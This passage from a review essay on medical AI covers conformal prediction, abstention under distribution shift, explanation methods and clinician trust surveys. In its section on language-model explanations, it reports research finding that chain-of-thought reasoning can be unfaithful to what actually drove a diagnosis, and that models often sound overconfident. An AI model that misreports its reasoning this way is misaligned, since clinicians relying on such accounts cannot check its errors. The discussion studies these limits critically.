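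Conformal prediction also doesn't guarantee that its definite answers, the sets with only one member, are right. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes a yes-or-no test in which 90% of sets contain both answers and the other 10% contain only the wrong one. Coverage is 90%, even though every definite answer is wrong. This case is extreme, but it shows why a device should not act simply because a set has one member.

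### Coverage at a new hospital

The conformal guarantee no longer applies if the new patients differ from the calibration patients. Mehrtens and colleagues trained and calibrated a model on tissue images from three medical centres. Coverage met its target on other images from those centres but fell below it on images from two new ones. It also fell when they changed only the proportions of healthy and cancerous images.

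Methods designed to correct for such differences do not always work. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied four conformal methods to pancreatic cancer samples from a new group of patients. Coverage was between 78% and 85%, below the 95% target, even though one of the methods explicitly adjusted for the difference.

Recalibration with local data works better. When Mehrtens and colleagues recalibrated on 1,000 images from the new centres, coverage returned to its target. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, recalibration on 1,000 outside images gave coverage of 90.2% against a target of 90%. A hospital could do this before it starts using a model, but it would need experts to label the cases and would have to repeat the work when its scanners or patients change. Collecting enough cases of a rare disease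 might take years.

### Declining to answer

A model that declines its most doubtful cases usually makes fewer errors on the rest. If the bleed detector had declined every scan on which at least one checking model disagreed with it, its error rate would have fallen from 20% to 9%, but radiologists would have had to read 45% of the scans without it.

The benefit of letting a model decline doubtful cases depends on whether those are the cases it would get wrong. Suppose a model would make 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and it declines 300 of the cases. If those 300 include 60 of the errors, the error rate on the remaining cases falls to 5.7%. If the model chose the 300 at random, the rate would stay at about 10%, and the staff would have extra work with no benefit.

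Breast screening is one of the more promising examples. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues of 41,469 past examinations in Utrecht. The researchers used half the women's examinations to set thresholds and the other half to test them. If the AI was certain, it decided alone whether to recall the woman for further tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the scan as usual.

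The AI was certain in 38% of examinations. Its area under the curve was 0.96 for those and 0.87 for the rest, so its certainty helped indicate how reliable its results were. The strategy would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, with nearly the same number of recalls. It would have missed one cancer found at screening because the AI was certain and wrong. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so they would benefit less from the saved time.

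All the Utrecht examinations came from one screening programme, so the study didn't test the strategy on a new population. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* came closer to this by testing a skin-lesion model on images from different devices.

| | Original source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal coverage (target 90%) | 90.4% | 84.2% |
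| Cases answered | 32.4% | 11.5% |
| Accuracy on answered cases | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The model was right to answer fewer cases when they came from a new source, but it should have declined more of them. Out of 1,000 cases from the original source, it would answer 324 and get about seven wrong. Out of 1,000 from the new source, it would answer only 115 and get about eight wrong.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found the same problem when it tested models on increasingly different data and on cancer images from another hospital system. The models became confidently wrong as the shift grew. A more encouraging result comes from *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, in which a conformal method flagged 112 of the 129 lymphoma samples that a model had misclassified in a new dataset. The method's usefulness depends on how many correct results it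 also flagged.

### Declining to answer in a control loop

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), which tested these methods on engineering data, observes that abstention "transfers the decision rather than resolving the uncertainty". In breast screening, the decision goes to a radiologist, who can read the scan later. An insulin pump cannot postpone its decision, because delivering no insulin is also a dosing decision.

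If a controller sets no new rate because its model's prediction is too uncertain, the pump can keep the last rate, return to the background rate or stop. Any of these may be wrong. The background rate gives too little insulin to someone whose glucose is rising after a large meal, and perhaps too much to someone whose glucose is already falling. Stopping a vasopressor could be worse, since the blood pressure of a patient in septic shock may fall within minutes. Engineers therefore need a fallback that is safe in the unusual conditions that made the prediction uncertain.

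Passing doubtful decisions to a person is also much harder when an insulin controller makes 288 decisions a day. If it passed on the same share as the mammography model, someone would have to make about 179 of them a day. Even at a rate of 1%, someone would have to make about one every night.

The conformal guarantee does not easily extend to closed-loop treatment. Each dose affects the patient's next readings, so they are not exchangeable with a calibration set from other patients. You et al. mention adaptive methods, which update the threshold as outcomes arrive. These would suit insulin dosing better than sepsis treatment because feedback is quicker, but they adjust only after errors have started to appear.

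### Language models

An ordinary classifier gives a probability for each possible answer. A language model produces text, and *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* points out that the text can sound confident even when the probabilities behind the words are very uncertain.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, but *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* notes that models tend to overstate their confidence. Researchers can instead use the probability that the model assigned to its answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found this promising for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. The method is harder to apply to a long explanation, where most words have little to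 do with whether the diagnosis is right.

Another method, semantic entropy, asks the same question several times. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes how it groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely they are spread:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all mean pneumonia, the entropy is 0. If five mean pneumonia and five mean a clot in the lung, it is 1. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared several methods on clinical questions and found that semantic entropy worked best overall, although it requires several answers to every question.

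Measuring the entropy of repeated answers can't detect an error that the model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0, just as ten identical correct answers do. This is a problem in medicine. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used the consistency of repeated answers to measure confidence, and found that models including o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were overconfident on difficult clinical problems.

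Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models decline medical questions they cannot answer in *Knowing When to Abstain*. They removed essential details from exam questions, added an option to abstain, or did both. Even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when they should have. Adding the option made most models more uncertain, while removing the details had a much smaller effect. This suggests that the models responded more to the form of the question than to whether they had the facts to answer it. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning helped little.

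Training models to recognise diagnostic uncertainty seems to help. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, models trained this way recognised it in hospital records with 59% to 66% accuracy, compared with 5.7% for the best standard model. Even the trained models were wrong in at least a third of cases. Most of these studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

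### Monitoring after release

Hospitals can also watch for a general decline in a model's performance. This is easiest when the correct answer soon becomes available, but someone usually has to reread the records or scans to find it. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that monitoring of radiology AI often relies on informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports, and so may detect new problems late.

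Even a hospital that labels every case promptly needs time to tell a real decline in a model's performance from chance. Suppose it has 50 sepsis cases a month, and the model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. The model now catches 35 cases a month instead of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a single month. The hospital needs about 110 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Collecting that many takes more than two months, during which the model misses about 11 patients it would previously have caught.

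The outcomes a hospital records also depend on which tests its doctors order. A raised level of troponin, a marker of heart damage, appears in the record only if somebody ordered the test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examined this using intensive-care data from several hospitals and found that estimates of a model's performance can mislead if they correct for differences in patients or in testing habits, but not both.

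Successful treatment also hides what would have happened without it. If 30 of every 100 flagged patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and treatment prevents half of these cases, the measured positive predictive value falls from 30% to 15%, as it might if the model had become less accurate. To tell the two explanations apart, a hospital might have to withhold some alerts, which would be hard to justify if it thought the alerts saved lives.

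Some warning signs can be detected without knowing patients' outcomes. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking how often their five models agree with the main product. A sudden change could come from a new scanner or a different mix of patients, and staff could investigate within days. Steady agreement would not rule out a problem, because the five models could be making the same new mistakes as the product.

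### How much warning is available now

These methods can already help a hospital decide which cases most need a person's attention, especially if the hospital recalibrates them on its own patients and checks the results for important patient groups. They are much less reliable when conditions change unnoticed, and none can guarantee that a particular confident answer is right.

That makes them more suitable for sorting scans than for controlling treatment. Apart from COMPOSER, nearly all the evidence comes from stored data or exam questions, and COMPOSER only advises staff. To automate sepsis treatment, a developer would still need to show that the model detects most of its dangerous errors and that the fallback is safe when it detects one.

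## Opacity and what explanations add

Models can't reliably flag their own mistakes, so it would help if clinicians could follow a model's reasoning and spot the mistakes themselves. Many learned models work in ways nobody can follow, and critics often give this as the reason such models should not make decisions about patients. Developers have responded with explanations, such as coloured maps laid over scans or lists of the measurements that raised a patient's predicted risk. These explanations are useful only if they describe what the model did and lead clinicians to better decisions.

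### Three sources of opacity

*How the machine thinks* distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring: secrecy, users' lack of technical knowledge, and the way machine learning works.

The first Epic Sepsis Model was opaque because its proprietary formula was secret. The formula was a weighted sum of facts about the patient, which a statistician could easily follow. *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* (Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of opacity extrinsic. A company can end it by publishing the formula.

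Insulin controllers are opaque to most people who wear them, because few patients could follow a Kalman filter. Engineers can follow one and teach others how it works.

A neural network that reads scans may combine millions of numbers. Neither publishing them all nor teaching a radiologist machine learning would explain why the network marked a particular shadow. Quinn and colleagues call this intrinsic opacity, and most of the debate is about it.

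Ending secrecy would help on its own. A doctor who saw antibiotic orders among the first Epic model's inputs might have guessed that its predictions partly reflected what clinicians already suspected, though only a test on patient records could show how much this mattered.

### The argument from opacity

The case that Quinn and colleagues make against opaque models can be set out in four steps:

1. Clinicians must be able to justify their decisions to patients, and sometimes to colleagues and regulators.
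2. They cannot justify a decision if they cannot follow the reasoning behind it.
3. Nobody can follow the reasoning of an opaque model.
4. So opaque models should not decide how to treat patients.

Quinn and colleagues base the first step on clinicians' duty to help patients and avoid harm. They add that opacity hides errors. For example, if a model wrongly predicts that treatment is futile, doctors might withhold it, and the patient's death would then appear to confirm the prediction.

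Opacity can also hide a value judgement. A model might recommend the chemotherapy that gives a patient the longest life, although she would prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects. If she and her doctor see only the recommendation, they may not realise there was a choice to discuss.

The argument has less force against models that only advise. A radiologist who checks a clot marked by software can justify her report by what she sees on the scan, even if she doesn't know why the software marked it. A closed-loop device gives nobody the chance to make such a check. If the argument is sound, it would help explain why opaque models mostly advise, but its second step is open to doubt.

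### Trials instead of explanations

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors could justify prescribing both drugs by their results. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, the computer scientist Regina Barzilay similarly says that clinicians use MRI scanners without really understanding them. On this view, a doctor can justify following a model with good evidence that it works in patients like hers. Banning opaque models would then harm patients wherever an opaque model is the most accurate option.

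Plausible but wrong explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that this was false.

This reply depends on evidence that most medical AI doesn't have, because researchers have tested few of the devices on the FDA's list for benefit to patients. Quinn and colleagues object most to relying on an opaque model that lacks extensive clinical testing, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

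In the chemotherapy example, trials can show that patients who follow the model's advice live longer, but they also can't show whether this patient wants that trade-off. Her doctor needs to know what the developers trained the model to maximise, and the developers can disclose this even if nobody can understand the model's calculations.

### From average benefit to single doses

Doctors prescribe drugs that help on average but harm some patients, and they watch for side effects. By the same standard, a closed-loop controller does not have to get every dose right. A trial of an insulin controller can count episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, just as a drug trial counts side effects, whether or not anyone understands the algorithm. To that extent, trial evidence can justify closed-loop control as it does drugs.

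A drug is the same substance every time, while a learned controller chooses an action for each combination of readings. A trial tests only the combinations that occur in it. Suppose 1,000 people in a trial wear a controller for 90 days, during which it makes about 26 million dosing decisions. If one person in 5,000 has an unusual condition that makes the controller give an overdose, there is still an 82% chance that nobody in the trial has it.

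Even a perfect record leaves some risk. If none of n patients comes to serious harm, the trial can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above roughly:

3 / n

For 1,000 patients, this is 0.3%. If 100,000 people then used the controller, the trial would not rule out serious harm to as many as 300 of them.

An engineer who understands a controller has other evidence about situations the trial missed, such as a proof that its dose never exceeds a cap. If the controller is a neural network she can't understand, she has to search for failures by simulation and may have to repeat the tests after retraining the network or changing the sensor.

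Opacity is therefore a bigger problem for the people who test a controller than for the clinicians who prescribe it. Nobody would read an explanation of every dose an insulin pump gives. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The case against autonomous black boxes seems right for sepsis treatment, where nobody knows a safe limit for every patient. It is less clearly right for insulin, where strict dose caps and a tested patient model could make an opaque controller acceptable.

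### Models that people can read

Developers can avoid opacity by building a model that people can follow. The simplest is a points score, such as two points for high lactate and one for a fast pulse, which a nurse could add up by hand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

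Interpretable models can be more complex than a points score. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that compare parts of a scan with typical examples learned in training. Others first predict features that a doctor would recognise, such as an irregular edge on a lump, and base the diagnosis on them. A radiologist who thinks the edge is smooth then knows why she disagrees with the model. *The Allure of Simplicity* cites a case-based model for breast lumps that Rudin and colleagues published in 2021.

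Quinn and colleagues describe an error that a readable model can expose. A model for patients with lung infections rated those with asthma as low risk. These patients had done well because doctors treated them more intensively, but the model had no information about the treatment. With a points score, a developer would see that asthma lowered the predicted risk and ask why.

The low risk was still a reasonable prediction of what happens under usual care. The danger is that someone will use it to decide who needs less care, mistaking a prediction for an estimate of a treatment effect. A readable model makes this mistake easier to notice when the result looks strange, as it did with asthma, but offers less protection when a misleading number looks plausible.

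A hospital has little reason to choose an opaque model over a readable one that is equally accurate. But if the readable model misses five more cancers in every hundred, its readability has to prevent at least as much harm in some other way to justify using it.

### Heat maps

Developers who keep an opaque model usually add an explanation afterwards. For scans, the explanation is most often a heat map that colours the areas that affected the result. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 imaging studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and the most common method, Grad-CAM, appeared in 20 of them.

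An image network contains many filters, each of which responds to some visual pattern. In the network's last filtering layer, every filter produces a coarse grid that records where in the image its pattern appeared. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a diagnosis would rise if each filter responded a little more strongly. It then combines the grids:

heat at a location = max(0, Σ wₖ × Aₖ)

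Here Aₖ is the response of filter k at that location, and wₖ is the filter's average effect on the score. The program enlarges the result and lays it over the scan.

The map is less precise than it looks. If a seven-by-seven grid covers an image 224 pixels square, each cell is 32 by 32 pixels, and a small nodule may fill only a corner of one. The map also shows where the network found something, but not what. A bright patch over the left lung could come from pneumonia or from a tube that patients with pneumonia often have. A radiologist who already suspects pneumonia will probably assume the patch comes from pneumonia. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, complained to Undark that people pick whichever of these "pretty pictures" they wanted to see.

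### Feature attribution

Developers of models that use patient records often divide the predicted risk among the inputs. A popular method called SHAP starts from the average risk and calculates how much each input adds.

Suppose a sepsis model has only two inputs, lactate and pulse. Without either, it gives a patient the average risk, 7%. With only her pulse it gives 12%, with only her lactate 17%, and with both 40%. Lactate adds 10 points if it is added first (7% to 17%) and 28 if it is added second (12% to 40%), so SHAP assigns it the average, 19. By the same method, pulse gets 14. The two add up to 33, the full difference between 7% and 40%. With more inputs, SHAP averages over all possible orders.

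An explanation such as "lactate: +19" describes how lactate affected the model's prediction. A doctor could easily misread it as evidence that lowering the patient's lactate would make her safer, but lactate may only be a sign of how ill she is.

The result also depends on the method. If the developer instead removed one input at a time from the complete model, lactate would get 28 and pulse 23. Another method, LIME, makes many small changes to the inputs and fits a simple formula to the model's responses, which can produce a third set of numbers. These calculations can all be correct because they measure different things, but a ward screen might label any of them the lactate's "contribution".

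Counterfactual explanations describe a small change that would have reversed the model's result, rather than dividing up the risk. For example, the model would not have flagged the patient if her lactate had been 1.9. Quinn and colleagues want explanations that let clinicians compare a decision with the rejected alternatives. Counterfactuals come closer to this, but they still describe the model, not the effect of a treatment.

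### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain itself in ordinary sentences, but it produces the explanation the same way as any other text. If it names a diagnosis first, it bases the explanation on that diagnosis and can fluently justify a wrong one.

Developers can instead ask for a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This often improves the answer, but the written steps may not be what determined the diagnosis. A model could diagnose pneumonia because the case resembles one in its training data, and still write a sensible paragraph about fever and cough. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges earlier findings that such explanations can be unfaithful to the model's decision, which makes them of little help in verifying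 it.

### Critics and defenders of explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to provide the trust, transparency and protection from bias that people expect of them for decisions about individual patients. They think explanations are better used for auditing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, about a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to find a system's flaws and biases. A bright patch on one X-ray proves little, but if the heat maps for 1,000 X-rays are usually brightest over the label of a portable machine, the developer has found that the system uses the label as a shortcut.

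Boris Babic, a philosopher and lawyer, and his colleagues make a more basic objection, summarised in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. An explanation of this kind comes from a second, simpler function that approximates the black box, while the black box still makes the decision. Suppose the simple function agrees with the model on 95% of patients. For the other 5%, it explains a prediction the model did not make. Even when the two agree, they may have used different inputs. Quinn and colleagues argue that if an explanation captured the model completely, the hospital could use the explanation instead of the model.

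*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that explanations are approximations but argues that they can still be useful. They might help clinicians understand roughly how a system behaves, justify decisions that relied on it, and make more accurate decisions. Researchers can test the last of these claims directly. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) also defends explanations against critics.

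### Whether explanations improve decisions

Most of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed reported that explanations helped, but the results for safety were much worse than the rest.

| What researchers measured | Studies | Studies with a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
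| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The figure for diagnostic decisions is probably too favourable, because it includes studies that compared clinicians who had both AI and explanations with clinicians who had neither. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The prediction added 5.2 points, and the further 0.8 points from the heat map were not statistically significant.

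The studies also had a median of just ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Those eight include some of the least encouraging results. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions and heat maps from an accurate model while they worked, but did not change their diagnoses. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations made the output harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate, without affecting trust. Clinicians' own reports of how well they understand an explanation are also not very reliable. When researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists, their actual understanding often differed from what they believed.

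Explanations may even make a wrong answer more convincing, which *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the "white box paradox". In one of the safety studies, researchers chose cases that the AI got wrong, and clinicians followed it in 86% of them. Two other safety studies had better results with systems designed to make clinicians stop and think, for example by presenting arguments for competing diagnoses.

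An earlier experiment raised doubts about heat maps as a safeguard. Jabbour and colleagues reported in 2023 that a deliberately biased model lowered hospital clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points in written cases. Adding heat maps did not significantly reduce this loss.

There is much less evidence on treatment decisions. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients without AI, with an AI-recommended dose, and with both a recommended dose and an explanation. The explanations improved accuracy slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. With only eight clinicians, the test could easily have missed a useful effect.

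The most promising recent result comes from Spitzer and colleagues, who randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Newer language models have since surpassed GPT-4.

| Help from GPT-4 | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no help | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
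| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise the model's mistakes, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses, a much smaller share than those who saw a list, but no smaller than those who saw hardly any explanation. The model's diagnoses were also more often correct when they came with step-by-step reasoning. A statistical adjustment for correctness still favoured the reasoning, but it had no significant advantage when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all three kinds of output were equally right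 or wrong. That comparison excluded many cases in which the reasoning could have helped, so it doesn't show that the reasoning was useless.

### What intensive-care clinicians want

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units and showed them a prototype that predicts when a patient will deteriorate, up to eight hours ahead. The prototype lists the three main factors behind each alert. Two explanation methods produced the lists. For one patient, the first method's list began with the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while the second method's list left it out.

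Most of the clinicians did not mind the disagreement as long as the alert was right. They would examine the patient either way. Six of the 14 said that accurate predictions mattered more to their trust than accurate explanations, and nine wanted evidence that the tool worked in practice. Seven asked for explanations that were short and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was. They thought explanations would be most useful to junior staff and in complicated cases.

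Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help clinicians trust a new tool and matter less as they gain experience with it. This is plausible, but they interviewed each person only once, and none of the 14 had used AI decision support at work. Every alert in the scenarios was also correct, so the interviews can't show how clinicians would react to a good explanation of a false alarm.

One senior doctor was happy to let such a system decide which patients to see first, but said, "I do not trust it to tell me what dose of drug to use". Explanations that disagreed did not bother the doctor, so a better explanation would probably not have removed the objection.

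## How much distrust slows adoption

A senior doctor might let an AI system rank patients but not trust it to choose a dose. Such distrust doesn't necessarily keep AI out of hospitals or limit it to giving advice. Doctors use some tools every day without trusting them much, and hospitals may never buy other tools that their doctors would trust.

### Four things called trust

People use the word "trust" for at least four things. In a hospital with a sepsis alert, a nurse might agree in a survey that AI is trustworthy, which is an attitude. When the alert pages her about a patient, she either acts on it or dismisses it, which shows her willingness to follow one output. The third is the managers' earlier decision whether to buy the alert, which they may have made without asking her. The fourth is continued use, since a year later staff may still be answering the alerts or may have learned to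 ignore them.

Staff members' opinion of AI, their response to a particular alert, their use of a tool, and the hospital's decision to keep it can each change without the others. A nurse who thinks well of AI should still dismiss a false alarm. Staff may keep using a tool they dislike because the hospital has built it into their work. A hospital may also cancel one they like to save money.

For *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, Starke, Gille and colleagues brought together 18 experts from fields such as medicine, philosophy and computer science. They note that these disciplines share no definition of trust in AI. They distinguish warranted trust, which comes from a system actually being trustworthy, from unwarranted distrust, which means refusing to rely on a system despite having good reason to rely on it.

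Starke and colleagues call low user trust a central obstacle to adoption. They also list scarce training data, doubtful improvements in real care, a lack of regulation and unresolved questions about payment, but they didn't measure how much each obstacle matters. They cite research in which trust affected people's intention to use AI, but people who intend to use it don't always do so.

### What clinicians say in surveys

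In the largest recent survey, the publisher Elsevier questioned 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026. Rai's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports that 49% used an AI tool for work and 50% believed AI was already improving patient care, but only 37% called AI tools trustworthy. The share calling them trustworthy was 54% in Japan, 49% in China and 43% in India, but 21% in the United Kingdom and 19% in the United States.

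Doctors and nurses gave very different answers. The table combines figures from Rai, from Elsevier's overview page *Clinician of the Future* and from Fierce Healthcare's *Docs more burned out, skeptical of AI than nurses, survey report finds*.

| | Doctors | Nurses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for work | 57% | 41% | 49% |
| Call AI tools trustworthy | about 32% | 42% | 37% |
| Say their institution provides good access to digital tools | 30% | 51% | 41% |
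| Say it governs AI well | 27% | 51% | 40% |
| Say it trains them well to use AI | 18% | 46% | 32% |

(The 32% is a calculation that assumes Elsevier gave the two professions equal weight, which roughly fits the other rows.)

Distrust is probably not the main thing holding back use of AI, because doctors trust it less than nurses do but use it more. Comparisons between countries are mixed. UK clinicians reported little trust in 2026, and only 34% used AI for work in the 2025 survey, according to HIT Consultant (2025). But American clinicians trusted AI even less, and Fierce Healthcare reports that North America had the highest use of AI tools made specifically for clinical work.

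Comparisons between groups can't show that trust has no effect, because the people within each profession who trust AI most may still use it most. But some other difference must outweigh doctors' lower trust, perhaps that they have more tasks AI can help with or more freedom to try new tools.

The survey's wording also limits what it can show. If 37% call AI tools trustworthy, some of the other 63% may be undecided rather than distrustful. "AI tools" covers everything from a chatbot to software that reads scans, and a doctor can sensibly trust one and not the other. Her answer about AI tools in general is also weak evidence of whether she would let a machine control a patient's treatment.

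Elsevier also has a commercial interest in the subject. HETT Show promoted Elsevier's own product, ClinicalKey AI, alongside the 2025 survey, which is a reason to be cautious about Elsevier's finding that clinicians rate specialised medical tools above general chatbots on every major measure, including reliability and safety.

Researchers with no product to sell found more enthusiasm in a university survey. In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, Ratnaparkhi, Moore and colleagues (2025) analysed answers collected in 2023 from 941 US physicians at teaching institutions. Of the 795 who could not use AI at work or did not know whether they were allowed to, 651 (82%) said they would use it if permitted.

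Of the remaining 146 physicians, who knew that they could use AI, only 77 (53%) reported using it. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and some of the 69 non-users may have had no useful tool available. Still, the gap between 82% and 53% is a reason not to treat the 82% as a forecast of adoption.

The figure may also be too high because physicians interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. Ratnaparkhi and colleagues asked coordinators at 4,405 training programmes to pass on the survey, and 645 confirmed that they had. Nobody knows how many physicians received it.

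More than half of the 941 physicians did not know whether their health system permitted AI. A hospital could fix that with a clear policy, without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

### Why use can grow while trust stays low

In Elsevier's surveys, the share of clinicians who used AI for work rose from 26% in 2024 to 48% in 2025, according to HLTH's *Elsevier Survey Reveals Growing Clinician AI Adoption Despite Trust and Training Gaps* (2025). The 2026 figure was 49%, so growth seems to have stalled. Some of the earlier jump could come from differences in who answered each year.

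Much of this use is fairly easy to check. Rai reports that 56% of clinicians who use AI for work use general tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot frequently or always. They mainly search medical literature, look up drug information, study, and prepare material for patients. A doctor who doubts an answer about a drug can check it in a reference book before prescribing.

A tool can save time even if its user expects it to be wrong quite often. Suppose a literature search takes a doctor 20 minutes by hand. A chatbot answers in two minutes, she spends five minutes checking the sources, and she starts again by hand if the answer is wrong. If that happens 30% of the time, her average is:

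2 + 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 minutes

The chatbot would save her time on average as long as it was wrong in fewer than 65% of cases. This optimistically assumes that she catches every error, but it shows why frequent use doesn't require much trust. An insulin pump with the same error rate would be useless, because nobody checks the dose before the pump delivers it. Low trust could therefore hold back automatic treatment much more than advice, although Elsevier's survey can't test this.

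The number of clinicians who use AI has levelled off, but existing users seem to be using it more for medical decisions. *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026) reports that, among clinicians who use AI for work, the share who use specialised clinical tools frequently or always rose from 22% to 34% in a year. That is a rise from about 11% to 17% of all clinicians. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors use these tools mainly for clinical decisions and second opinions on complex cases, while nurses use them mainly for monitoring patients and supporting care decisions.

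Chatbots also avoid most of the practical obstacles that slow hospital software. A doctor can open one on her phone without a purchase, a contract or a connection to patient records. Use of AI nearly doubled in a year while most clinicians were still unwilling to call it trustworthy. This suggests that low trust alone does not stop adoption when a tool is easy to get and its answers are easy to check.

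### How distrust compares with other causes

Few surveys have asked people to rank distrust against other obstacles. One that did is Carta Healthcare's *92% of Healthcare Leaders Won't Trust AI at Scale Without Deep Clinical* (2026), which asked US healthcare leaders what slows AI adoption:

| Obstacle | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty connecting AI to the electronic health record | 44% |
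| Lack of an executive sponsor or budget | 37% |
| Competing priorities | 33% |
| Clinicians' trust | 26% |
| Ongoing cost | 26% |
| Uncertainty about regulation | 26% |

This survey is weak evidence. Carta Healthcare sells data services that combine AI with clinical experts, and its announcement gives no sample size. The headline figure, that 92% of leaders consider healthcare expertise critical in an AI vendor, is convenient for a company that offers such expertise. The respondents were leaders, who deal with budgets and contracts every day and may see less of what happens at the bedside. Nurses might well give a different ranking.

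Evidence that AI works in practice was the top encouragement for physicians in the 2023 survey by Ratnaparkhi and colleagues. 81% said it would encourage them to use AI, and 73% said the same of better integration with their daily work. Their most common worry, selected by 79%, was that AI would make clinical errors. These answers don't separate distrust from other explanations for slow adoption very well, because wanting proof that a tool works can reflect distrust but is also a reasonable condition for buying anything.

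Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 cancer-care professionals and one developer of medical AI for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*. They found that some acceptance came before a tool was in use, and that it grew once the tool fitted into daily work. Poor integration can therefore look like distrust, because clinicians never get the experience that would make them trust the tool. However, most participants were already using, introducing or evaluating AI, so people who had rejected it were poorly represented.

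Distrust can also come from a tool's failure. Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, held focus groups with 19 people who worked with or had an interest in AI at the Texas Medical Center. They heard that the Epic sepsis model had worn staff out with alarms and made them somewhat less trusting of later AI tools. If a hospital then struggles to introduce a better tool, distrust is part of the reason, but so is the earlier decision to install a model without adequate local testing.

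Many clinicians seem to leave part of the judgement about trust to their institutions. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their normal work, while the experts concentrated on technical features and accuracy. The clinicians also reported little organisational or legal support for dealing with errors. Persuading them that a model is accurate would not give them that support. (Fear of liability may also make them cautious about tools they consider accurate.)

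A tool that doctors fully accept can still fail to be useful. Marwaha and Kvedar (2022), in *Crossing the chasm from model performance to clinical impact*, point out that someone has to match each prediction to a suitable action, and that developers often choose the action somewhat arbitrarily or leave the choice to clinicians. For example, a model might correctly predict that a patient will probably return to hospital within a month. If she needs home visits and the hospital has no nurse to make them, the prediction won't help her, even if her doctor trusts it.

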